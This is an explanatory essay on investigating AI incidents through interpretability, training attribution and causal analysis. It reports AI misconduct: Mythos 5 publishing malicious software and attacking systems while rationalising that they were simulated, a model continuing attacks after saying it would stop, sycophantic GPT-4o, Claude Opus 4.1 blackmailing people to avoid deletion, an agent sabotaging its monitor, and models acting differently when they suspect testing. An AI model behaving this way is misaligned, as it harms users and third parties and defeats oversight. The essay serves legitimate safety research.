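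Investigators could also use steering to check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. The researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested, and used the difference as a pattern for test awareness. Adding this pattern made the NLA texts refer to evaluations more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. An investigator could subtract the corresponding pattern from Opus 5 and rerun AISI's scenarios. If the model then attacked in far more than 1% of runs, its earlier good conduct would seem to have depended on suspecting a test. The investigator would also need to try subtracting a random pattern of the same size instead, because any disturbance to a model's activations can make it behave worse.

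### What the tools found after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic used two interpretability tools, an NLA and a template lens, in its September inquiry into the break-ins by its models. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text. A high score for "perhaps" suggests the model was in a state that often leads to that word, even if it wrote something else.

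In the incident where Mythos 5 published malicious software, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The sentences that said this contained no words of uncertainty such as "probably", but such words scored high at 11.6% of token positions in them, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, 44 (19%) came with NLA text indicating that they were real.

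In one of these cases, the model wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout, while the NLA text described a real Stripe page that had loaded. The difference may reveal a doubt that the model did not write down. But the page was real and had all the features of a real Stripe page, so the activation may have contained only a description of the page, and the verbaliser may have added the word "real".

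The 19% figure would be easier to interpret with a baseline from an exercise that really was simulated. If an NLA produced such text for 1% of actions in that exercise, 19% would be strong evidence of doubt, but if it did so for 15%, the evidence would be slight. Anthropic reports no such baseline alongside the 44 cases.

Researchers also applied the NLA to answers in which Mythos 5 claimed that its actions were harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), the NLA's texts repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted if at least ten tokens had such descriptions in at least three of five NLA runs. Anthropic notes that the quoted phrase may simply describe the answer, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and was likely to continue.

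Anthropic asked the unreleased research model that broke into a stranger's system whether it would proceed if it knew that a target was real. The model answered no in 225 of 300 cases, but continued anyway in 210 of those 225. The NLA texts repeatedly described rationalising in 10 of the 210. As a control, researchers looked at answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable sign of rationalising.

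This control doesn't rule out the innocent reading, because an answer in which the model decides to stop contains no argument for continuing that an NLA could describe. A better control would use answers in which a model correctly argues that its surroundings are simulated and continues. The comparison may also have been small. The model continued in all but 15 of the 225 answers to this question, and if the control used only those 15, a true rate of 5% would have produced no cases about half the time.

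Anthropic called the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own, and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That assessment seems right. Anthropic had been more confident in the system card for the model's June release, which said its interpretability analyses indicated that Mythos 5 was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. Those analyses identified a relevant tendency before release, but the company's audits gave no warning of how severe the incidents would be.

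### Should the model's own statements rank higher?

Anthropic most trusted the model's chain of thought and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It was less certain about reruns and interpretability tools, which depend on technical choices and leave more room for interpretation.

These tools call for caution. Anthropic published its NLA method only in May 2026, and NLAs produce false claims about their input at a substantial rate. The template lens produces a score for a single word, whereas a chain of thought covers the whole session and anyone can compare it with the recorded actions.

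But evidence can be inaccurate even when people are experienced at reading it. Anthropic's first account of the Mythos 5 incident was wrong because it relied on what the model had written, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's answers often did not match its actions. The chain of thought and the follow-up answers can also share an error, because the same model produces both from the same misleading record, so their agreement is little extra evidence that either is accurate.

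Anthropic's practice differs somewhat from its ranking. The company was most confident in graded comparisons between conditions, such as its reruns, and these were a large part of its case against the July explanation. It also reported that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Ranking the evidence by purpose would be more useful. Written reasoning and NLA texts are both good sources of hypotheses, which an investigator should then test by changing something and measuring the effect. Anthropic's published interpretability results for these incidents come from reading activations, not altering them. A stronger experiment would identify the activation pattern that represents the target being real, strengthen it just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, and count the attacks. If attacks became much rarer, the evidence that the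 target was real had probably registered too weakly in the original run. If the attacks continued even though the model now consistently answered that the target was real, its choice of action probably did not depend on that belief.

### Explanations that look right for the wrong reason

Older interpretability methods can produce convincing but misleading pictures. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several ways of making these maps by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. The network lost what it had learned, but some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, because those maps had mostly traced edges in the image. Investigators who saw such a map outlining a pedestrian could have concluded that the network had recognised her, even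 though the method might have produced the same outline for a network with random parameters.

Other methods passed the test, including the simplest, which uses the plain gradient. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders and found that features from trained and random language models got similar scores on common automated measures of interpretability. So features that people can easily name are weak evidence that a tool has found something the model learned.

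Another problem is that several explanations can pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical tasks. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list and check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits, or parts of a network, could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's responses when researchers altered its internal values, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

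Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors, and a network raises a warning when exactly one of them reports an obstacle. The network could use different algorithms to do this. It might check that at least one sensor has reported an obstacle and that they have not both done so. Or it might check for the first sensor without the second, and then for the second without the first. Both algorithms give the right answer for all four combinations of readings, so the outputs can't show which one the network uses. Altering the network's internal values would normally help identify the algorithm, but Méloux and colleagues show that more than one candidate may remain even then.

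The networks studied were tiny, and it's unclear how often the problem would affect findings about large models. An inquiry also doesn't need a unique explanation for every purpose. If two accounts of the red-light failure both predict that removing the glare would make the car stop, the inquiry can rely on that prediction. The difference matters when the accounts imply different repairs or different behavior at another junction. The inquiry should then report both and look for an experiment that distinguishes between them.

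### Networks that move cars and robots

Most of these methods come from research on language models. A driving or robot-control network produces movements, and researchers choose the words they use to describe its features.

*Words in Motion* (2025), by Ömer Şahin Taş and Royden Wagner, made some progress in interpreting networks that forecast how road users will move. Probes could recover features such as speed and direction from the activations. Adding the pattern for a feature to the activations changed the forecasts, which remained physically feasible. These networks don't drive, but a wrong forecast can cause a crash, as it did in Tempe.

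In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Bear Häon and colleagues studied two openly available models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They found internal patterns linked to ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening these patterns changed the behaviour of simulated robots and a physical robot arm.

These experiments show that some internal patterns can influence movement. Finding out which pattern was responsible for a particular accident is harder, partly because a movement consists of many small commands. At 20 metres per second, a car whose heading is wrong by half a degree drifts sideways by

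$$20 \times 3 \times \sin 0.5^\circ \approx 0.5 \text{ metres}$$

in three seconds. If the network sends ten commands a second, about 30 commands contribute to the drift, and none of them may look unusual by itself. An attribution graph for one command would explain a tenth of a second.

Testing whether swapping an internal value would have prevented the drift requires a simulator, as does any other rerun in which the car leaves its recorded path.

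### From the computation to its effects

Even a complete and correct account of the network would not explain how the model's behaviour leads to its effects. In the red-light example, patching showed that the glare suppressed the braking signal. An investigator would also need to know about the car and the road to find out whether a normal braking signal would have kept the car out of the junction.

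Suppose the car was travelling at 13 metres per second and the normal signal would have started the brakes 20 metres before the stop line. On a dry road, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 12 \text{ metres}$$

and stops in time. On a wet road that allows only half that braking, it needs about 24 metres and crosses the line at

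$$\sqrt{13^2 - 2 \times 3.5 \times 20} \approx 5.4 \text{ metres per second}$$

The internal fault is the same in both cases. Whether the car enters the junction as a result depends on the tyres and the weather, and whether anyone is hurt depends on who else is there.

Activations were also a poor guide to the harm that Mythos 5 caused. Fifteen systems installed its malicious package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. The model got into a company's database with a leaked password from one of these systems. The library removed the package in less than an hour. To estimate what would have happened if it had stayed up for a day, an investigator would need download records and knowledge of who installs new packages. Similarly, to estimate the effects of a pricing model, an investigator would need a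 model of how other traders respond.

Internal evidence can still help investigators choose which change to examine. If patching had implicated B instead of A, they would have little reason to calculate braking distances for a repaired A.

### Tests for an internal explanation

An inquiry should ask for several things before it relies on an internal explanation:

- The researchers worked on the exact version of the model that was running, with the recorded inputs, and examined the moments that mattered to the accident.
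- They wrote down in advance what altering the representation would do to the action, and the prediction held in runs that they had not used to find the explanation.
- They both inserted the representation where it had been absent and removed it where it had been present, and looked for backups that could hide its effect.
- The effect was larger than that of a random change of the same size, and the tool did not give the same result on a network with random parameters.
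- The representation distinguished the accident from similar cases that ended well.
- A second method with different weaknesses supported the finding, and a second team looked for another mechanism that would fit equally well.

The runs in AISI's tests are a natural set of similar cases to compare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. A representation thought to encode the intention to attack should appear before those actions in most of the nine runs, and much less often at comparable points in the other 34. If it appears equally often in both groups, it can't explain why the model took unsanctioned actions in only some runs.

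Few explanations of a large model would pass every test today, so an inquiry has to decide how much evidence to require based on how it will use the finding. Modest support is enough for a clue about where to look next, but a finding that a fleet is safe to return to the road after a repair needs much more, including reruns of the repaired model. The researchers should also disclose how many analyses they tried. If they made attribution graphs for 20 moments and could make sense of only five, they should report the other 15 as well.

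## Tracing the behaviour back to training

Interpretability may help explain how Mythos 5 came to choose an attack, but not how it acquired the tendency. Where the tendency came from matters for preventing a recurrence, because a developer usually builds its next model with largely the same data and methods.

Language models go through several stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

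An investigator can search these stages in three ways. The cheapest is to test checkpoints, the copies of the model the developer saved during training, to find when the behaviour appeared. This narrows the search, but many things change between two checkpoints. A stronger test is to retrain the model without a suspected component, such as a dataset or a reward. But retraining a large model is expensive, and two runs on identical data can differ by chance. The third way is to estimate mathematically how much each training example contributed to the behaviour.

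### Rewards that favoured flattery and goblins

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had limited flattery.

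Invented numbers show how harmless changes can combine. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary reward and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

$$R_{\text{frank}} = 8-3w \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 6+3w$$

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once w exceeds one third. If w starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2, either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer leads by 7.2 to 6.8.

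The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that trial had the same weakness as the new reward, since both measured whether users were pleased. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

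The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published it within about a week of the release and called it an early assessment. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the ratings, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI had better evidence about why its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). A "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared the model's attempts at the same training tasks, some of which contained creature words and some of which didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the attempts with creature words higher.

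Mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion when the Nerdy instructions were absent. OpenAI found creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data too, and thinks reusing models' outputs as training examples helped the habit spread. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress the habit in its coding tool.

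### The search after the Mythos 5 incidents

Anthropic found no single root cause for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

Anthropic first ran 12 simulated scenarios five times on each of its recent models and graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. But several older models, including Opus 4.8, scored slightly worse than Mythos 5. Biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, therefore doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise.

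Anthropic also searched the records of reinforcement learning for attempts in which a model recognised a rule and argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, these fell from 3.4% of attempts early in training to 2.0% late in training. In about 0.025% of attempts, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions, such as guessing credit card details, by reasoning that a website was simulated. These cases became rarer during training, and most came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were faulty and could not be solved as intended.

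If reinforcement learning had consistently rewarded biased reasoning, the rate should have risen. It fell, which is good evidence against that explanation, but the faulty tasks may still have contributed. The cases in training were much milder than the incident, and Anthropic doesn't know how closely the two are related. The websites in training were simulated, so the model could have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. Retraining from an early checkpoint without the faulty tasks would be a more direct test.

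Anthropic compared two versions of the model that continued from the same checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning. One became Mythos 5, and the other trained on more tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks in which the model earned reward only by accepting failure.

| Version | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | about 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment tasks | about 2.8 |
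| Mythos 5 as released | about 4.1 |

Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training because it suspected they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable. Its alignment tests at the time showed a small difference that was within the usual variation between runs. The company now considers the omission a mistake. Mythos 5 was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the missing tasks may not account for the whole difference in behaviour.

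The comparison shows that the extra tasks reduced the biased reasoning, but it shows less clearly what caused it. The shared checkpoint already reasoned this way, so the cause came earlier.

An investigator can also test a suspected source of a behaviour by adding it to a model's training. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat on tasks for a high reward. This variant attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested, including Mythos 5, did so. Learning to cheat can evidently lead to such attacks, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the Mythos 5 incident.

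### Estimating the influence of one example

Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how a model's output would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained. The usual formula is

$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here z is the training example and z′ is the output under investigation. Each ∇L is the gradient, or set of slopes, of the model's error on that item at the end of training. H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the average training error vary with the parameters. Dividing I by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the error on z′ if z were removed. A large positive value means z helped the model produce z′.

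Suppose a model has one parameter and predicts the same cooling demand every day. It trains on 100 days with an average demand of 5, so it predicts 5. If the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the demand, H is 1. For a training day with a demand of 10 and a test day with a demand of 9, the slopes of the error are 5 − 10 = −5 and 5 − 9 = −4. Their product is 20, so removing the training day should raise the error on the test day by 20/100 = 0.2. Retraining without that day raises it by 0.203.

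The calculation is much harder for a large network because H has a row and a column for every parameter. For one of BCOOLER's networks, H would contain over 640 billion numbers. Researchers therefore approximate H, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended this approach to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with neural networks.

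Early tests of these approximations on language models were discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to trace harmful answers back to the harmful examples. The methods did well when half the examples were harmful, but when only 8% were, their top choice was correct at most 21% of the time. A simpler method, choosing examples with similar internal activations, was correct at least 96% of the time, but similarity doesn't prove that an example had an effect.

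In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check methods that rank training sentences by their influence on a model. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the cases that only the full model got right. They then examined the ten sentences that each method ranked highest. For one rule, which allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", up to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things that the fact connected, such as Paris and France. Many of the others mentioned only one.

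One model had learned roughly 660 facts from Wikipedia. After the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact and retrained the model, it lost only 261 of those facts. The filter may have missed some wordings, or the model may have guessed correctly from related text. Either way, a list of the sentences that state a fact may not explain why a model gets it right. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead to "unwarranted blame". Their experiments took 1,730 hours of processor time, even with small models and a sample of the data.

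A newer method, described in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), is far more accurate. It calculates influence exactly by following each example's effect through every training update. In tests that removed random sets of 1% of the fine-tuning data for the language model Gemma-2B, its predictions of the resulting errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of actual retraining, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that such a calculation takes about as much computation as training the model. One calculation can predict the effect of removing any set of examples, but only on one output.

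This accuracy depends on repeating the original random start and data order, so a developer has to record both. Without those records, an investigator can predict only how retrained models would behave on average. If two runs on identical data produce models that attack in 10% and 30% of cases, studying the data can't explain the difference.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

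*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports similar results from training on bad advice. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

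Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make such advice more likely. Those characters would also behave badly in other ways. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that a second process is also involved, so the explanation isn't settled. But if Wang and colleagues are even partly right, the behaviour depends on what the model learned in pre-training as well as on the fine-tuning data.

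Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for that earlier source in a million web documents, a stand-in for the undisclosed pre-training data of four models. The documents that most activated the relevant features were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably produce the misbehaviour, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. The subject matter alone was therefore not enough in fine-tuning. The documents could still have helped to form the features in pre-training, because text may have a different effect at that stage.

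In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked which of the bad examples mattered most. They ranked 5,900 examples of bad career advice by influence score, removed some and retrained the model, with 12 runs for each condition.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
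| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores clearly contain information, but they don't identify a few examples as responsible for the misbehaviour. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295 of them, produced slightly more misbehaviour than training on all of them. The examples can substitute for one another, like the two units in the braking network, so removing a few has little effect even though a few are enough to produce the misbehaviour. The most influential examples also differed between models.

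### Is there a root cause to find?

In engineering, a root cause is usually an underlying fault that people could remove to prevent the failure. No single piece of bad career advice meets that description, but the dataset as a whole does, because training on good advice doesn't have the same effect. Similarly, OpenAI could trace the mentions of goblins to one reward without finding the first mention. "Root cause" therefore fits datasets, rewards and groups of tasks better than individual examples.

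Even at that level, a behaviour may have several causes. In the invented calculation for GPT-4o, undoing either change would have prevented the flattery. Mythos 5's biased reasoning may come from a mixture of pre-training, faulty tasks and missing alignment training, with no component explaining it alone. But Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, and it reported few retraining tests of possible sources. "No single root cause" therefore describes what that search found and doesn't prove that none exists. An inquiry should ask which components the developer tested by retraining the model without them. Otherwise a company could too easily cite the complexity of training and stop looking.

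A developer can still make useful repairs without knowing the root cause. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o while it was working out what had gone wrong. Anthropic can remove faulty tasks whether or not they contributed to the attack, and it has added tests based on the incidents. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

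Monitoring internal features may give earlier warnings. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although their behavioural tests showed no misalignment until the share was higher. But they knew which behaviour they were looking for and compared a model before and after a short period of training. Finding an unknown problem after months of training would be harder.

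Further training can also suppress a behaviour without removing everything the model learned from the bad data. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of examples of good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. But after longer training, the model fine-tuned on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one fine-tuned on secure code. A developer who tested only for malicious answers could have missed this difference.

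## Deciding what counts as a cause

By this stage investigators may have a log, some rerun rates, a finding about an internal representation and a suspect dataset. To get from this evidence to a cause, they have to say what would have happened if something had been different, which is harder to know when the model is opaque.

### The but-for test

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. Suppose a warehouse robot runs into a worker. Its detector missed her, its emergency brake failed, and someone had left a safety gate open. Write D, B and G for the three failures, with 1 for a failure that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. If any working safeguard would have prevented the injury H, then

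$$H = \min(D, B, G)$$

Changing any one of the three to 0 makes H equal 0, so each failure is a but-for cause. The test gives no reason to call one of them the cause and the others contributing factors.

Now suppose two controllers can each shut the same cooling valve. Both send the command in the same second, and a clinic overheats. With P and Q for the two commands,

$$H = \max(P, Q)$$

The valve would still have shut without P because of Q, and without Q because of P. Under the but-for test, therefore, neither controller caused the clinic to overheat, although their commands were the only reason it did.

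Opacity makes the test harder to apply even in the simple case. Someone has to rerun the model to find out what the robot would have done if it had detected the worker, but an end-to-end network may have no separate detector to correct.

### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

In 2005 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of *actual causation* that handles cases like the valve. The investigator writes each relevant fact as a variable, with an equation for how it depends on the others. In a version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of facts caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

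- The facts and the outcome all occurred.
- Changing those facts, while holding some other facts at the values they actually had, would have prevented the outcome.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

In the valve accident, the two commands together are the cause, and each is part of it.

Holding other facts at their actual values matters when one factor acts first and keeps another from acting. Suppose the first controller shut the valve at 2:00, and the second would have shut it at 2:01 if it had still been open. Under the but-for test, the first command was not a cause, because the valve would have shut anyway. Under Halpern's definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the second controller sent no command. The valve would then have stayed open without the first command, so the first command was a cause. To distinguish this case from the one with simultaneous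 commands, the investigator needs accurate log times but doesn't need to look inside either controller.

Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how close a factor came to being decisive. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor alone, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

| Invented accident | k | Degree for each factor |
|---|---|---|
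| Three safeguards fail, and any one would have prevented the injury | 0 | 1 |
| Two controllers shut a valve, and either command is enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| Eleven cars stop at a junction, and six are enough to block it | 5 | 1/6 |

In the last case, five of the other cars have to leave before the sixth makes the difference. The degrees for the three failed safeguards add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole and can't be used to divide costs.

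If the eleven cars all run copies of the same model and stop for the same reason, an investigator can count eleven factors, each with a degree of 1/6. But changing the model would free all eleven cars at once, so the model, counted as one factor, has a degree of 1. The figure of 1/6 is useful for deciding whether to tow a particular car, and the figure of 1 for deciding whether to change the software. A company would have an obvious interest in quoting the smaller figure. An inquiry should count a shared fault once, however many vehicles it affected.

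All these verdicts depend on the list of variables and the equations. The investigator can take many of the equations from the code when the software is hand-written, but has to estimate them from reruns for a learned model, and usually gets probabilities instead of fixed rules. Hidden backups inside the network also cause errors, because a route whose true degree of responsibility is 1/2 can look either decisive or irrelevant.

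### Faulty compared with what?

Investigators can compare a failed brake with the same brake working as its maker specified. They have no equivalent comparison for a faulty model because nobody specified what its parameters should have been, so "the same model without the fault" could mean several different programs.

Suppose a car hits a cyclist, and its model hits the cyclist again in 90% of reruns in a good simulator. A repaired version, released after the accident, does so in 5% of reruns. Compared with that version, the original model looks like the cause. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to install the update. But the repaired version may differ from the original in dozens of ways, and the company may have trained it on this accident, which it could not have done beforehand.

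An investigator could instead retrain the model on the original data from different random starting parameters. Suppose these copies hit the cyclist in 60% of runs on average. Then the particular parameters in the car made some difference, but most of the problem came from the data or the training method. Retraining without a suspected part of the data could narrow this down. The Decoder reports that METR wants the most thorough independent inquiries to include such experiments.

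A third option is to compare the model with a careful human driver. If a simulated driver hits the cyclist in 70% of runs, the model did worse than a person would have, but a person would probably have hit the cyclist too. This comparison is relevant to whether the company should have put the car on the road. The result depends heavily on the speed and reaction time assumed for the simulated driver, as it did in Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision.

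Which of the three comparisons is correct depends on the purpose, so the report should state which one it uses. Otherwise, an engineer and an insurer reading the same report could assume different comparisons, and "the model caused the crash" could be true for the engineer and false for the insurer.

### How likely is it that the factor was necessary?

Rerun rates can support a more exact answer than yes or no about whether a factor caused an outcome. Pearl defines the *probability of necessity* as the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the factor, given that both occurred. Nobody can measure this directly, because the same event can't happen both with and without the factor, but the rates of the outcome in reruns under each condition can set a minimum for it.

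From one point in the record of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began its attack on the software maintainer in 83% of reruns, and the worst of three other models did so in 13%. Imagine 100 cases that both models face under the same conditions. Mythos 5 attacks in 83. The other model attacks in 13, and even if all of these are among the 83, that leaves 70 attacks that would not have happened with the other model. Writing p₁ for the rate with the factor and p₀ for the rate without it,

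$$PN \geq \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.83-0.13}{0.83} \approx 0.84$$

Given that Mythos 5 attacked, there was at least an 84% chance that the other model would not have. The chance is exactly 84% if the other model attacks only in cases where Mythos 5 would too.

The same rates also set a maximum, (1 − p₀)/p₁. In the cyclist example, the retrained copies avoid the collision in 40 of 100 cases, so using one of them could have prevented at most 40 of the original model's 90 collisions, or 44%.

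| Comparison for the car that hit the cyclist | Collision rate | Probability that the original model was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired later version | 5% | 94–100% |
| Copies retrained on the same data | 60% | 33–44% |
| Simulated careful human | 70% | 22–33% |

The choice of comparison alone moves the answer from almost certain to less likely than not.

The 84% minimum depends on several assumptions. The reruns must resemble the incident closely enough for their rates to apply to it, even though a language model invented the replies that followed the starting point. Whatever determined which model was running must not also have affected the chance of an attack. This assumption holds in the experiment because the researchers chose the model. The rates must also be accurate. If each came from 100 runs, sampling error could lower the minimum to about 74%.

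The 84% figure also applies only from that point onwards. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes a way of diagnosing agents' failures, notes that when a whole task is rerun, later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. That is a good reason to hold the earlier record fixed. But because the other model started from Mythos 5's earlier choices, 84% may understate the difference that using Mythos 5 made to the whole session.

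Several factors can each have a high probability of being necessary for the same outcome. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, cites an experiment in which, in 86% of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for whether it could keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction the rate was 18%, so the probability that the instruction was necessary for the blackmail was at least (0.86 − 0.18)/0.86, or 79%. A comparison with a better-behaved model might give an equally high figure for the choice of model. Both figures could be right, just as all three failed safeguards were but-for causes.

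The essay also lists ways an edit can mislead. It may remove only part of the factor, change something else by accident, or have no effect until the investigator removes a second factor as well. Each of these can make the calculated minimum wrong even though the arithmetic looks sound. Trying many edits is also risky, because one of them is likely to make the behaviour disappear.

Even a high value doesn't identify which property of the model mattered. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or merely confused. The model is the but-for cause in both cases, but each needs a different repair.

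### Testing attribution on accidents with planted answers

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies these definitions in a working system for groups of robots and software agents. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. After an accident, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and grades the rest using Halpern's definition and the 1/(k + 1) rule. It then reruns the events without each proposed cause and reports the cause only if removing it lowers the risk of the outcome. Separately, it checks whether each agent broke a duty the operator had registered.

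The duty check matters because an agent can be a but-for cause without doing anything wrong. In one attack that Du and Chen staged, a malicious agent sent a harmful command only if a harmless message from another agent had arrived, which made that message necessary for the damage. In 600 incidents built on this attack and a related one, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility was always 1. Audita never classified it as culpable, because it had broken no duty. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes another test that could help, which estimates after the event how far an agent's behaviour was intentional.

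To compare methods, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a set of over 1,000 simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. They based the types of accident on 42 public records of real ones and built a known correct answer into each simulation. Audita matched these answers exactly. The other methods included language models that read the log and name a culprit, which did worst when two agents jointly caused the accident or when the cause was an action that nobody took.

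In one group of 74 incidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because another agent had not sent a command to halt. When the list of suspects left out that other agent, the language models blamed an innocent one in 67–100% of runs. In 300 other accidents where nobody was at fault, the language models always blamed somebody, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none", while Audita blamed nobody. The main language model in these tests, Qwen2.5-72B, dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a good reason to check any finding of cause that a model writes.

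Audita's perfect score shows only that the program applies its definitions correctly, because Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the same ideas of cause, degree and duty. The score can't show whether those definitions identify what an engineer or a judge would call the cause of a real accident. Anthropic faces a similar problem in its research on explaining models, where the true causes of a behaviour are usually unknown. It tests an explanation by checking whether the explanation predicts how changes to the prompt will alter the behaviour, which at least doesn't require planting a known cause beforehand.

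The duties need scrutiny too. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In another test, with teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, at least 95% of the failures counted as joint, because one agent had made the mistake and the agent that combined the answers had a duty that, if met, would have prevented the failure. Someone who hadn't given the second agent that duty would have blamed only the first. After a real accident, the companies involved would argue about which duties each agent had.

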